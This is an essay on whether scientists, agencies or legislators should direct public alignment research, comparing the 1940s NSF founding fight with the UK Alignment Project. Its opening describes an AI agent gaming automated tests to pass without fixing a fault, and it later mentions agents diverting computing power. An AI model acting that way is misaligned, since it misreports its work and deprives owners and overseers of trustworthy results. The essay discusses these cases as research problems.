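# Who should direct publicly funded alignment research: scientists, agencies or legislators

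## What it means to direct research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour. In one failure it studies, a company asks an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing and running code) to repair a faulty program, and counts the job as done when the program passes automated tests. The agent uses a trick to pass the tests without fixing the fault. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, treats this gaming of tests as a standard case of misalignment, in which the agent collects a "proxy score" and its owner gets nothing useful. Researchers do not yet have a dependable answer to why training produces such behaviour, how to detect it or how to prevent it. According to the *International AI Safety Report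 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers want, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Much alignment research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have begun to fund it too, for instance through the Alignment Project, an international grant fund that the UK AI Security Institute has led since 2025. Someone has to decide which research this money supports. The United States debated who should make such decisions for science in general between 1942 and 1950, when the engineer Vannevar Bush wanted a foundation run by scientists and Senator Harley Kilgore wanted one answerable to elected officials.

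### Why governments pay

If a lab spends $20 million on a reliable way to catch agents that game their tests and then publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. Economists call this a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, applies this reasoning to safety research. The costs are fixed and upfront while the benefits spill over to others, which is the standard reason for public research grants. The study presents the resulting shortage of exploratory research as a strong suspicion, and without measurements the argument supports little more than that. It also suggests compulsory insurance as another remedy, which could push insurers or labs to fund the research jointly.

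Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a version of the problem in which one AI provider serves several competing firms. Travel agencies that use the provider's chatbot lose reputation when it gives customers bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Competition generally drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider's own safety training would help all the agencies, but the provider may spend too little on it because it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors like these, not catastrophes.

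The gap is probably wider for larger harms, because the people who suffer them may have no dealings with the lab. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, the price of image software does not reflect the harm to victims of fake intimate images.

Some findings also cost a lab money. If a researcher shows a month before release that a new model games its tests, the lab must either fix the model or sell it with a known fault, and a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Safety research also takes computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes a lab that can use its chips to serve customers, develop stronger models or run safety experiments, so more computing power for safety leaves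 less for the other two. (Gan's baseline gives safety 5 percent, but this figure is assumed, not taken from any lab's accounts.) *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) goes further and argues that profit incentives steer company research away from the harms of products already in use. Part of its evidence comes from lawsuits, including claims that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers, though lawsuits are a rather indirect guide to what a company has chosen to study.

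University researchers could in principle fill the gap, but most cannot afford to. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the labs hold internal systems more capable than anything they sell. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that work requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing power is often difficult for outsiders. Grants can solve part of this problem. The UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, typically offers £50,000 to £1 million per project, together with computing power "beyond typical academic reach". But even with a grant, a researcher needs a lab's consent to study its unreleased models.

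Governments also have a more self-interested motive. In its press release on the fund, the UK government called lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and said it expected progress on alignment to help keep Britain competitive.

### The case for leaving it to the labs

The obvious objection is that labs already have commercial reasons to do this research. An agent that fakes its test results is a bad product, and customers will eventually notice. Labs also use their own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus warns investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine the company from within. Labs have made large promises on this basis. Gan recalls that in 2023 OpenAI pledged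 a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems.

In Pinter's model, market prices can also restrain the agents themselves. When agents divert computing power from useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin. An agent that cares partly about its firm's profit then has more reason to return to it. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, and this loss reduces profits without affecting the agent's score, which weakens the restraint. Each firm treats the chance of that loss as fixed, so it ignores how much its own agents add to it. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values to put into the equations, and their central answers implied little diversion "for now". Guesses from language models are weak evidence for setting a research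 budget, and Pinter presents the exercise only as exploratory. The model also gives a reason for public action, because a small shift of spending from AI capacity to checking on agents can raise welfare if firms make it together.

The prospectus also supports both sides. It warns that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so other people bear any damage beyond that.

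The objection therefore holds for only some alignment research. Labs have strong reason to fix the faults that their customers complain about, but much less reason to study harms to strangers or to pay for years of theory that might show their preferred methods to be a dead end. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a critic, Dai, who holds that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". OpenAI would hardly accept that description, but it says that the field needs independent teams whose ideas may not fit any one company's plans.

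A government gains very little by paying for alignment research that the labs would have done anyway. The AI Security Institute's call for its Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right test, but it is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim to pass it. Whether public alignment research adds anything depends heavily on who picks the questions and projects, and on how much they know about the labs' current work.

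### The five decisions

Directing research means making five decisions: how much to spend, on which questions, on which projects, when to stop a project, and who appoints and dismisses the people who make these decisions. A hypothetical grant shows how they fit together. A computer scientist at an American state university wants $600,000 over three years to study how to catch coding agents that game their tests. The money would come from a new alignment programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that supports basic research outside medicine.

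Congress settles **how much to spend**, normally in two separate laws. An authorisation defines what the government may do, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. It can create the alignment programme, restrict it, and name a sum that Congress may later provide, but it provides no money itself. An appropriation lets the agency commit funds and make payments from the Treasury for stated purposes, usually within a stated period. If the authorisation for the imaginary programme names $100 million a year and the appropriation provides $30 million, the scientist is competing for a share of the $30 million.

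Congress often appropriates less than it authorises. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, recounts that a 2002 law authorised NSF's budget to grow from $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion over five years, but Congress appropriated $5.89 billion in the final year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised roughly $81 billion over five years and appropriated almost none of it. Widder complains that such laws also give the agency new duties, which bind it whether or not Congress provides the money. Congress can also fund a programme that no current law authorises, because the requirement to authorise first comes from House and Senate rules, not the Constitution.

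The next decision is **which questions** to fund. The authorising law might specify only "research on the safety of AI systems", leaving agency officials to fill in the rest when they write the call for proposals. The British call, for example, names two priorities: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A method for catching agents in the act fits the first priority fairly well. If the call had named only the second, the scientist would have had to change the proposal to fit or not apply, and reviewers would never have seen the original idea.

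When people talk about who controls science, they usually mean who decides **which projects** to fund. Other researchers in the field often judge the proposals (peer review), but officials may do much of the choosing before and after. The AI Security Institute describes its procedure in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications, assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked on their plans and budgets with the institute's staff before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals and 60 succeeded. The first stage eliminated about 700 applications and the second eliminated 41, so whoever ran the first stage rejected far more applications than the final panel did.

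If the imaginary proposal succeeds, the agency must also choose a legal form for the award, which affects how much direction comes with the money. The U.S. Code, in *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), describes three forms. A procurement contract buys property or services for the government's own benefit or use. If NSF wanted a finished tool for testing the agents in its own offices, it would sign a contract. A grant supports a public purpose authorised by law, and the agency expects no substantial involvement during the work. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to be substantially involved. Our scientist receives a grant, and so is fairly free to direct the work.

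In the second year, a lab releases agents that cheat in a way the scientist's method cannot detect. Somebody must now decide **when to stop**. The agency could let the project finish in the hope of a general lesson, or end it and spend the remaining money elsewhere. A specialist is likely to judge best whether the method can be rescued, but may also be the scientist's friend, or hope for similar patience with their own project next year. Timing also matters more here than in most sciences. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. A decision to stop that needed a new law would therefore come far too late. Projects can also end for reasons unrelated to their results, if Congress provides no money for the following year or a new administration dislikes the subject.

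The last decision, **who appoints and dismisses**, is the furthest from the laboratory and affects all the others. The president chooses NSF's director, with the Senate's consent, and the members of the National Science Board, who govern the agency and serve six-year terms. *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (CBS News, 2026) reports, on the word of one board member, that the administration dismissed all 22 sitting members in April 2026. Such a dismissal changes who oversees the agency when the next call for proposals goes out, but does not by itself cancel the scientist's grant.

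### Who could decide

There are four candidates for these decisions. Working scientists know which questions are ready to be studied and which methods have already failed, but they also receive the funding. Agency officials can compare many projects and step in while the work is under way, but their judgement depends on the agency's ability to hire people who understand the subject. Legislators control the funding and answer to voters, though few of them could assess a proposal on coding agents. The president's appointees answer to an elected president and can act quickly, but they usually leave when that president does. Frontier labs are also close to the decisions, though nobody proposes that they make them. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and says that the gift has no influence on which projects are selected.

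The five decisions can be divided among scientists, agencies and legislators. Congress could set the budget and the broad questions, officials could write the call, scientists could rank the proposals, and a president could appoint the director who signs the awards. American practice roughly follows this division, and most real disputes are about the boundaries between the parties' roles.

"Political control" is ambiguous here because legislators are politicians and agencies work for one. It can mean control by a legislature, mainly through laws and budgets, or by an executive, which can also appoint and dismiss officials and instruct agencies. The two can conflict. In January 2026 Congress's appropriators rejected a 57 percent cut to NSF's budget, and about three months later the White House dismissed the agency's board. Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, concludes that the agency's standing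 in the executive branch collapsed while the appropriations committees continued to defend it.

Anyone who argues that scientists should answer to elected officials therefore has to specify which officials, and for which of the five decisions. Wanting Congress to set alignment research priorities by law is consistent with objecting when an appointee cancels a grant that Congress has funded.

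## The fight over control of American science, 1942 to 1950

### The wartime office

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. In June 1940, before the US had entered the war, Vannevar Bush, then head of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt a committee of civilian scientists to develop weapons. Roosevelt agreed, and a year later expanded the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put OSRD's total spending at more than $536 million, across over 2,500 contracts. The money paid for work on radar, rockets and penicillin and for early research on atomic fission, among other things.

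OSRD contracted out nearly all of this work to universities and firms. In its weapons branch, small sections of specialists drafted projects with military officers, a committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. The medical branch worked more like a modern grant agency. Laboratories submitted their own proposals, panels of the National Research Council (an arm of the National Academy of Sciences) gave each a letter grade, and OSRD usually funded what the panels recommended. Contracts specified the problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the contractor. They were short, often about six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well, so OSRD could end a weak project by letting its contract expire.

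Scientists made almost all of these choices, although the atomic research began at Roosevelt's explicit request. Congress supplied the money from 1941, and Bush reported directly to Roosevelt, who trusted him.

Gross and Sampat find that ten states received about 90 percent of the money. The two largest weapons divisions, for radar and rockets, spent most of their funds at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). MIT's president and a Caltech physicist both sat on the committee that ran weapons research. A. N. Richards chaired the medical branch while remaining a vice president of the University of Pennsylvania. At the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *Hearings on Science Legislation* (1945), he reported 582 medical contracts, 317 of them in the North Atlantic states and 6 in the Rocky Mountain states. He said that this roughly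 followed the location of medical schools. OSRD also had a good reason to prefer institutions that already had the staff and buildings, because it wanted results quickly. None of this shows favouritism, but an outsider would have found it hard to rule out.

Patents caused open conflict because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. Firms that had spent years on a product feared that if they made a small improvement at public expense, they might lose the right to use it and the government might license it to a competitor. After long negotiations, OSRD gave contractors the first claim to patents and kept a free licence for military use. It kept the stricter terms for medical research and the big university programmes.

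### Kilgore's bills

Senator Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat and small-town lawyer, admitted "utter, absolute ignorance" of science and technology, according to Kevles in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995). He learned about it from wartime hearings on how the country used its technical resources. His first bill, in 1942, proposed an Office of Technological Mobilization, and *Technological mobilization* (1943) contains the hearings on it. Time reported that a new association of 73 engineering colleges had endorsed the bill, so the universities did not oppose Kilgore from the start. A second version, in 1943, would have given the government rights over inventions from any research that had used federal money, facilities or staff since 1941. Industry, many scientists and the military objected strongly.

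By 1945 Kilgore wanted a peacetime science foundation whose research would serve social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. The president would appoint its director, and people from outside science would sit on its board. The public would own the inventions the foundation paid for, every region would receive some of the money, and the social sciences would be eligible for it.

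S. 1850, a compromise bill of 1946, is the best guide to how this would have worked. Kilgore introduced it with Senator Warren Magnuson, who had sponsored the rival bill based on Bush's ideas. *National Science Foundation* (1946), from the Senate Committee on Military Affairs, contains the bill's text and a long defence of it. The president would appoint, with the Senate's consent, a full-time administrator who would hold all the legal authority. The administrator would have to consult a part-time board on every major question of policy, programme or budget. The board could not overrule the administrator, but it would see all the foundation's information and could send its own recommendations, including dissents, to the president and Congress. The president would appoint nine board members, who had to be "especially qualified" to promote the bill's aims but did not have to be scientists.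 The chairs of the scientific committees would join them.

Under the geographic rule, at least a quarter of research funds outside defence would go to the states for use at public colleges and universities. Two-fifths of that money would be divided equally among the states and the rest by population. Out of $10 million, at least $1 million would be divided equally and $1.5 million by population. Each college could choose its own projects within standards set by the administrator. At least another quarter of the funds would go to nonprofit institutions, wherever they were.

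The patent terms were evidently influenced by OSRD's trouble with its industrial contractors. The results of publicly funded research would normally be free for anyone to use. A contractor that had put substantial money of its own into an invention could keep some rights, but only after the agency had made every reasonable effort to find someone who would do the work without that concession. The administrator would report these exceptions to the president and Congress every quarter.

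### Bush's report

Bush wanted federal money for science as much as Kilgore did. Kevles writes that Bush, partly to head off the senator, persuaded Roosevelt to ask him for a report on postwar policy. Roosevelt died before it was ready, and Bush delivered *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued as NSF 2023) to President Harry Truman in July 1945. His main economic argument was that industry would eagerly apply new knowledge but neglect basic research, because such research is "essentially noncommercial". Bush also argued that the war had used up existing knowledge faster than anyone was replacing it.

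Bush set out five principles that any programme of support had to satisfy:

1. Funds must be stable over several years, and the agency should be able to commit money for five years or longer.
2. The people who run the agency must owe their places only to their interest in its work and their ability to promote it, and must understand research.
3. The agency should pay outside organisations to do research and run no laboratories of its own.
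4. Universities and institutes must keep control of their own policies, staff and methods.
5. The agency must be responsible to the president and Congress, with audits, reports and budgets in the usual way.

Vannevar Bush proposed a foundation with nine unpaid members, whom the president would choose for four-year terms. These nine, rather than the president, would appoint the director and the members of five divisions, after considering names from the National Academy of Sciences. The divisions would recommend who should receive research money and periodically review the quality of the work.

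Bush wanted to keep the foundation out of any existing department because departments have practical goals and are under constant pressure to show results, whereas basic research is speculative and may show none for years. If the two competed for money inside one organisation, he argued, research would always lose. His plan left out the social sciences, which he regarded as little better than political propaganda. It also had no formula for dividing money by region, because he believed that a small number of very able people produce most scientific progress. He thought that giving the government a free licence to use patents would normally protect the public well enough.

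Magnuson introduced a bill along these lines as soon as the report came out. According to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*, Bush told the committee advising the government on the atomic bomb on the same day that the bill closely followed his recommendations and that Kilgore would probably introduce one too.

The fight between Kilgore's and Bush's camps was mostly about who would appoint the people who picked research projects. Neither man asked for politicians to pick them. Both camps wanted the foundation to fund outside research and run no laboratories, and both promised researchers freedom in their methods. Bush thought Congress should set a separate budget for each division and leave the spending within it to the foundation. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs wanted the same, and would have left "the allocation of funds to specific projects" to scientific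 staff except in unusual circumstances.

### The bill that Truman vetoed

The Senate passed S. 1850 in July 1946, but the House did not act on it. Republicans then won control of Congress and took up a plan much closer to Bush's. The Senate passed its version, S. 526, by 79 votes to 8 in May 1947, according to the *Legislative History of the National Science Foundation Act of 1950*. Both houses later approved a final text.

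Under S. 526, the president would appoint the foundation's 24 part-time members with the Senate's consent. They would have to meet only once a year. Every two years they would choose nine members as an executive committee, which would exercise the foundation's powers and have to meet six times a year. The committee would appoint the director, unless the full 24 preferred to do so, and would decide what the director could do. The foundation could have any number of divisions below the director, each under a committee of part-time members that would run the division as well as advise it.

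If the director had approved a long series of poor grants, the president could not have dismissed him, because the director worked for the executive committee. The president could have complained to the committee's nine members, but the foundation's other members had chosen them. Congress could have cut the budget, but that would have taken money from good projects as well as bad ones.

Truman refused to sign the bill on August 6, 1947. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* notes that James Webb, then his budget director, was among those who advised the veto. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), Truman first objected that the bill would put national policy and large public funds in the hands of people who were "essentially private citizens". The Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, and Truman argued that he could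 not do this through a director whom "two layers of part time boards" insulated from him.

He also objected that the members, rather than the president, would appoint the director of an important federal agency and more than 70 part-time officials. The director would chair a committee of government departments and advise the president on coordinating their research, so someone the president had not chosen would lead work that was the president's responsibility.

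Truman also thought the structure was unworkable. The bill put no limit on the number of divisions or, in most cases, on the size of their committees, and it added special commissions of eleven people to survey whole fields of research. This objection was probably his weakest, because OSRD had relied heavily on part-time committees and had worked well, though the president had chosen its director and the war discouraged delay.

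Truman's last major objection was to a conflict of interest. The foundation would decide who received grants, and its membership qualifications would ensure that most members worked for eligible institutions. He wrote that this would "inevitably give rise to suspicions of favoritism", however honest the members were. He thought it unfair to the members and to universities that deserved an impartial decision. He proposed that scientists advise part-time, and that full-time officials make the decisions and take responsibility for them.

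Kilgore's committee had made much the same case in 1946. It pointed out that federal criminal law already barred people with private jobs from government posts where their decisions might affect their employers. The law for the Maritime Commission was stricter and required members to have cut all financial ties with shipping companies at least three years before appointment.

### What Bush's supporters could answer

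The best replies are in Bush's report, which anticipated most of these objections two years before the veto. Bush could answer the objection about accountability with his fifth principle, under which the president would choose the members, Congress would control the money, and auditors would check the accounts. Truman also wanted the power to choose and remove the director, which Bush thought would expose research to the pressures of ordinary government.

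Bush said he had modelled the appointment and duties of the foundation's members on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which he had once chaired and which had promoted research on flight for thirty years. The committee is a less helpful precedent on conflicts of interest. It did most of its research in its own laboratories, so its members had far less money to hand out to their own employers.

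Bush argued that the government could not recruit competent people without accepting conflicts of interest. Under the existing law, he wrote, it would be "virtually impossible" to persuade anyone with a private job to serve. He therefore asked Congress to relax the law, but still bar members from taking pay from any profit-making institution that received money from the part of the foundation they dealt with. This would have excluded an engineer on the payroll of a company with a contract, but not the kind of person Truman had in mind, a professor whose university had just applied for a large grant.

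Truman's remedy would also have reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. The advisers would still have come from the same universities as Bush's members, but a full-time official would have had to sign each award and defend it.

### The 1950 Act

In 1948 members of Congress and Truman's advisers worked out a compromise. The Senate passed it, but the House version never reached a vote, and the two houses took two more years to agree on a text. Truman signed the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) on May 10. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), he said that the act "satisfactorily met" his objections.

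The president chooses both the director and the National Science Board, with the Senate's consent. The board may first recommend candidates for director. Its 24 members must be eminent in science, medicine, engineering, agriculture, education or public affairs, so they need not all be scientists. The director serves for six years "unless sooner removed by the President", but the Act has no similar clause for board members, which is relevant to the dismissals of April 2026.

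**Approval of awards.** The director runs the foundation under policies that the board sets. Under the original Act, the director could not make a final decision on a research contract, grant or fellowship until the board had reviewed and approved it "in each instance". The board could not delegate this duty to its executive committee, except for minor changes to awards it had already approved.

The board appoints a committee of at least five people for each division. S. 526 would have let such committees run their divisions, but under the Act they only advise.

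One of the foundation's objectives is to strengthen research throughout the country and "avoid undue concentration". Kilgore's geographic formula is gone, and the closest remaining provision applies only to fellowships. If applicants are of substantially equal ability and there are too few awards for all of them, the foundation should spread the awards widely among the states.

Each research contract had to deal with patents on inventions in a way that protected both the public interest and the contractor's fair claims, which left the foundation to work out the balance case by case.

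**Conflicts of interest.** The director may not hold another job and needs the board's approval to hold any position at an institution the foundation funds. Board members may keep their jobs, and the Act exempts them from several restrictions on officials' private dealings, except in matters that directly involve the foundation. A professor may sit on the board while their university applies for grants. Truman called this arrangement unfair in 1947, but he accepted it once he could appoint and dismiss the director.

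The Act lists the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and engineering sciences "and other sciences", which allowed support for social science but did not guarantee it. The table compares the outcome with what each side had wanted.

| Decision | Kilgore's side (S. 1850) | Bush's report | The 1950 Act | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much to spend | Whatever Congress finds necessary, with fixed shares for states, health and defence | Stable funds, with commitments of five years or more | Annual appropriations under a low ceiling, with no fixed shares | Neither |
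| Which questions | Basic and applied research, including social science | Basic research and long-range military research | Basic research under board policy; defence work at the defence secretary's request | Bush |
| Which projects | Administrator decides, scientists advise | Members decide on the advice of scientific divisions | Director proposes, board approves each award | Bush |
| When to stop | Administrator decides, committees evaluate | Divisions review quality and revise support | No separate rule | Neither |
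| Who appoints and dismisses | President appoints the administrator | President appoints the members, who appoint the director | President appoints both, and may remove the director | Kilgore |

Bush's side won most of the decisions about the research itself, while Kilgore and Truman won on who would appoint the director. The last row may matter most, because a president who chooses both the director and the board can influence every decision in the rows above.

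### What the delay cost

Bush had estimated that the foundation would need $33.5 million in its first year and $122.5 million in its fifth. The 1950 Act allowed at most $500,000 for the first year and $15 million a year after that. Congress provided $225,000 for the first year, less than 1 percent of Bush's estimate.

By then other agencies had taken over much of federal research. The Office of Naval Research was already paying for basic work in subjects including astronomy, chemistry, psychology and nuclear physics. Congress had created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and by 1950 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had seven institutes. Bush had wanted one civilian agency to cover medicine, the natural sciences and long-range military research. Instead, Kevles estimates that about 90 percent of federal research and development money came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy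 Commission.

The dispute was not the only cause of this. The Atomic Energy Commission was created before the veto, and the Cold War would have brought large military budgets whatever Congress did about the foundation. Truman also pointed out that S. 526 provided no new money. The foundation could only have received funds that other agencies agreed to transfer. A foundation that opened in 1947 would also have started with little money, but it would have had three more years to establish itself before the Korean War, when the defence research budget more than quadrupled.

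The delay hurt Bush's agency more than his ideas. Kevles observes that the military and the Atomic Energy Commission largely followed the advice of leading academic scientists and gave money to the people and universities that seemed most capable. Bush had not wanted the armed services to dominate peacetime research, but they gave scientists considerable freedom.

### How historians differ

Kevles describes the fight as a conflict between two purposes for public science. Kilgore wanted research to serve social ends under political direction, while Bush wanted to insulate research from political control and let private initiative turn the results into benefits. Kevles adds that scientists' postwar freedom came from a political decision, which politicians could reverse. By 1965 the political scientist Don K. Price was remarking that Kilgore's ideas were "slipping up on us again".

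Daniel Lee Kleinman's *Politics on the Endless Frontier* gives more weight to the structure of American government. Power was divided among committees, agencies and parties with little discipline, so well-connected scientists had many places to press their case and a single coordinated research policy was hard to achieve.

Jessica Wang argues in *Liberals, the progressive left and the political economy of postwar American science* (1995) that many liberal and left-wing scientists supported presidential control of the foundation, according to JSTOR Daily's summary. They wanted its goals to come from voters, and they distrusted both the military and Bush's elite. On Wang's reading, the two camps disagreed about how experts should serve a democracy, and the divide was not simply between scientists and politicians.

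Bush may also have wanted more accountability than his reputation suggests. He told Congress in 1947 that the foundation should be "fully responsible to the people, and this means to the Congress". A history from the National Academies Press records that Bush and his colleagues wanted research bodies to get their money directly from Congress, free of control by any operating agency. Both accounts fit his report and suggest that he objected mainly to control by the executive. But he had a motive to speak this way in 1947, because Congress was friendly to his bill and he had lost most of his influence at the White House when Roosevelt died. He also never explained how Congress could correct a bad director except by cutting the budget or changing the law.

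### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the 1940s no company owned what scientists wanted to study, so a physicist with a grant could build an instrument and examine the atomic nucleus without anyone's permission. Today an AI lab can refuse researchers access to its unreleased models, and a foundation designed as either Kilgore or Bush proposed would not change that.

When Bush argued for control by scientists, he mostly meant professors. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs estimated that before the war universities spent 70 percent of their research money on basic research, while industry spent only 5 percent. Today many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so a board of leading experts could include employees of the firms under study. Truman worried that members would favour their own universities. A lab's employee could also have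 a reason to steer money away from research that might embarrass the lab. Bush's rule against members taking pay from profit-making recipients of funds would not cover that employee if the lab took no public money.

Alignment research also has a more definite goal than the research Bush wanted to protect, which had no practical aim in view. Governments fund alignment research because they want safe AI systems, perhaps soon. OSRD is a closer match, but it had a nearly unlimited budget, a military that would use the results, and a war that persuaded the best scientists to drop their own work. Gross and Sampat warn against applying OSRD's methods too widely. AI also changes too quickly for another five-year dispute over an agency's design.

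Part of Truman's case does not apply in other countries because it rested on the US Constitution, which separates the president from Congress and makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws. In Britain, whose government leads the Alignment Project, ministers sit in Parliament and answer to it, so the choice between executive and legislative control is less stark.

Penicillin is probably the nearest wartime parallel to dealing with a frontier lab, because drug companies held skills and facilities that the government needed. Richards told the Senate that four firms agreed in December 1941 to share information through OSRD's medical committee. They supplied the drug free for clinical studies until February 1943, when the government began to pay. By then one firm had given away more than $80,000 worth. The firms wanted to help win the war, and successful trials would create a large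 market for their product, whereas alignment findings can reduce a lab's sales.

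## Public alignment funds and who controls them

### The Alignment Project

Bush and Kilgore expected Congress to pay for their foundation. The Alignment Project instead pools money from governments, charities, investors and AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, runs the project.

AISI opened the fund on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners. Four draw on public money: the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main public funder of research) and the mission agency ARIA. The others are Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and two smaller backers, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.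 Six more partners joined in February 2026, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Their money brought the fund to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Few of the partners have published what they gave. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. CIFAR promised up to C$1 million for Canadian research. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists on top of the original £15 million. Microsoft did not disclose its sum, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*. Neither press release gives the British government's own share, so the published figures do not show whether taxpayers provide most of the money.

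The later contributions probably almost doubled the number of projects. Before they arrived, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, appealed online for more funders. He wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund needed another £13 million to £17 million to support them. The new partners added £12 million, and AISI funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted applicants. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award was about £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them.

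The roughly 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the awards went to recipients in eight countries. The funded projects cover a wide range of subjects. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives around an AI system, including what it remembers and forgets, could keep it under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read.

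The fund has a board of seven advisers. Five are university researchers: Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar. The other two are Buck Shlegeris, who heads the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It is unclear how much power the board has. The February 2026 press release describes the fund as "led by" the board, but on the fund's website AISI says only that the advisers will guide its direction and research focus. The published rules for choosing projects give the board no role. This is closer to the part-time advisory role Truman had in mind for scientists than to Bush's idea that they should make the decisions.

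Bengio sits on the board and founded LawZero, which received one of the 60 awards. There is no sign that he had any say in that award, and AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first review of an application's quality onwards. But an outsider would struggle to check for conflicts, because the rules do not name who makes the final choice.

### From call to award

The $600,000 that the imaginary American computer scientist wanted would have suited the Alignment Project well, since it converts to roughly the average award, but the three-year term would have been too long. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects, and only 4 to 6 months for those that AISI pays for directly. OSRD's wartime contracts were about that short.

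Applicants to AISI's Alignment Project had six weeks to apply, from 30 July to 10 September 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for a short outline, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and results, and 200 on the budget, plus a list of up to five earlier pieces of work. Newcomers to alignment may apply, but AISI warns that people without evidence of successful research in their own field are less likely to be approved.

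AISI first checks that the applicant is eligible. An American university is eligible if it can receive money from NSF. The lead applicant must also have an employment contract with the university, which rules out most doctoral students. The outline then goes to AISI's researchers, whom the fund calls research sponsors. They judge it on the fund's five criteria, which include relevance and the team's capability, and it must pass all five.

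Most rejections came at this first stage, and Irving wrote that he and AISI's alignment team reviewed the applications together. A small group of government scientists therefore had the most influence over which projects were chosen. They had to work quickly because AISI had promised results a week after the deadline. AISI gave rejected applicants no individual feedback, so scientists would not have found out if it had misread their outlines.

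AISI also chose the research questions. Its two official priorities, set out in *Our priority research areas*, are broad enough to admit most alignment research, but the detailed agenda under them covered some areas more fully than others. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* acknowledges that many of its questions concern scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. AISI said it wanted to describe other areas in similar detail later and would gladly fund projects outside its list.

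In the second stage, each shortlisted applicant works with a research sponsor for about four weeks. The sponsor may suggest a narrower question or a different method, and helps match the budget to the work. For the imaginary scientist, this could be the most useful part of the process, since few university departments employ anyone who has tested frontier models. The sponsor does not sit on the panel that assesses the finished proposal, a rule AISI adopted to avoid "advocacy bias".

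That panel makes recommendations, and the Selection Board Panel then decides. AISI's later account of the first round refers to expert reviewers and a moderation board, which are presumably the same two groups. But the guidance also allows each of the fund's partners to review and score applications by its own criteria. A partner could then decline to pay for a project that the board liked, or prefer one that the board had ranked lower. The published rules do not explain how the partners and the board would resolve such a disagreement. OpenAI's position is simple, at least by its own account, because it gave its money late, to pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved.

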